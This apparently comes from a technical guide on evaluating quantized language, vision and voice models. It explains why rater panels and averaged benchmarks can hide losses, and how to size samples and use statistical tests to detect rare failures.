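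Raters can also miss faults that an automatic test would catch. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small language models could still define rare words after quantization. Below 4 bits, models with up to about 2 billion parameters often lost this knowledge but still wrote fluently. Raters who judge only how natural a text sounds could give such a model the highest score. A developer who plans to use it for education or translation should therefore also check the facts in its output.

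Averaging can hide a change even when a developer runs several automatic tests. *GHOST-Q* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images. Five of six quantized versions stayed within 2 points of their originals on a general benchmark. One of the five, a 4-bit version of Idefics3, lost 257 correct answers and gained 145 on a test of whether an object is in a picture, so its accuracy fell by 1.24 points. On another test of the same ability, it lost 67 and gained 127, so its accuracy rose by 1.22 points. Both changes were significant, but the average of the two scores barely moved.

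A panel's average score can stay the same even when the outputs get worse for one group of prompts. If scores rise by 0.05 points on the 90% of prompts that are in English and fall by 0.45 on the 10% that are in Japanese, the average doesn't change. A developer who wants to claim that the compressed model matches the original in both languages has to set a margin for each and collect enough ratings in each.

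### Rare failures

A compressed voice model may occasionally skip a sentence, or an image model may produce a badly distorted face. A panel that sees no such failures may have looked at too few outputs to find them.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at a one-sided confidence level of 95%:

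p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

| Outputs checked, no failures seen | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 100 clean outputs, a developer cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%. For a service that produces a million outputs a day, that rate would mean almost 30,000 failures.

The relevant sample size is the number of different outputs. If five raters all score the same 30 recordings, they supply 150 ratings, but the model has only 30 chances to fail. Extra raters make it more likely that someone notices a fault. If the panel would notice only half of all failures, finding none in 100 outputs is compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

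The original may sometimes fail too, so the developer may need to know whether compression made failures more common. Suppose the original never fails on the test prompts and the compressed model does. The compressed model must then fail at least five times for a one-sided McNemar test to be significant at the 5% level. Four failures are too few because, if both models were equally likely to fail, all four would come from the compressed model one time in sixteen. If the compressed model fails on 1% of prompts, the developer needs about 670 prompts for an 80% chance of seeing five or more failures.

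Few panels can judge that many outputs, but a program can do much of the checking. For a voice model, speech-recognition software can transcribe thousands of recordings and flag those with missing words for people to hear. The developer also has to estimate how many failures the software misses, for example by planting known ones. If the software catches 80% of the planted failures and finds none in 5,000 new recordings, the failure rate is probably below 0.08%. That limit covers only the kinds of failure the software can detect.
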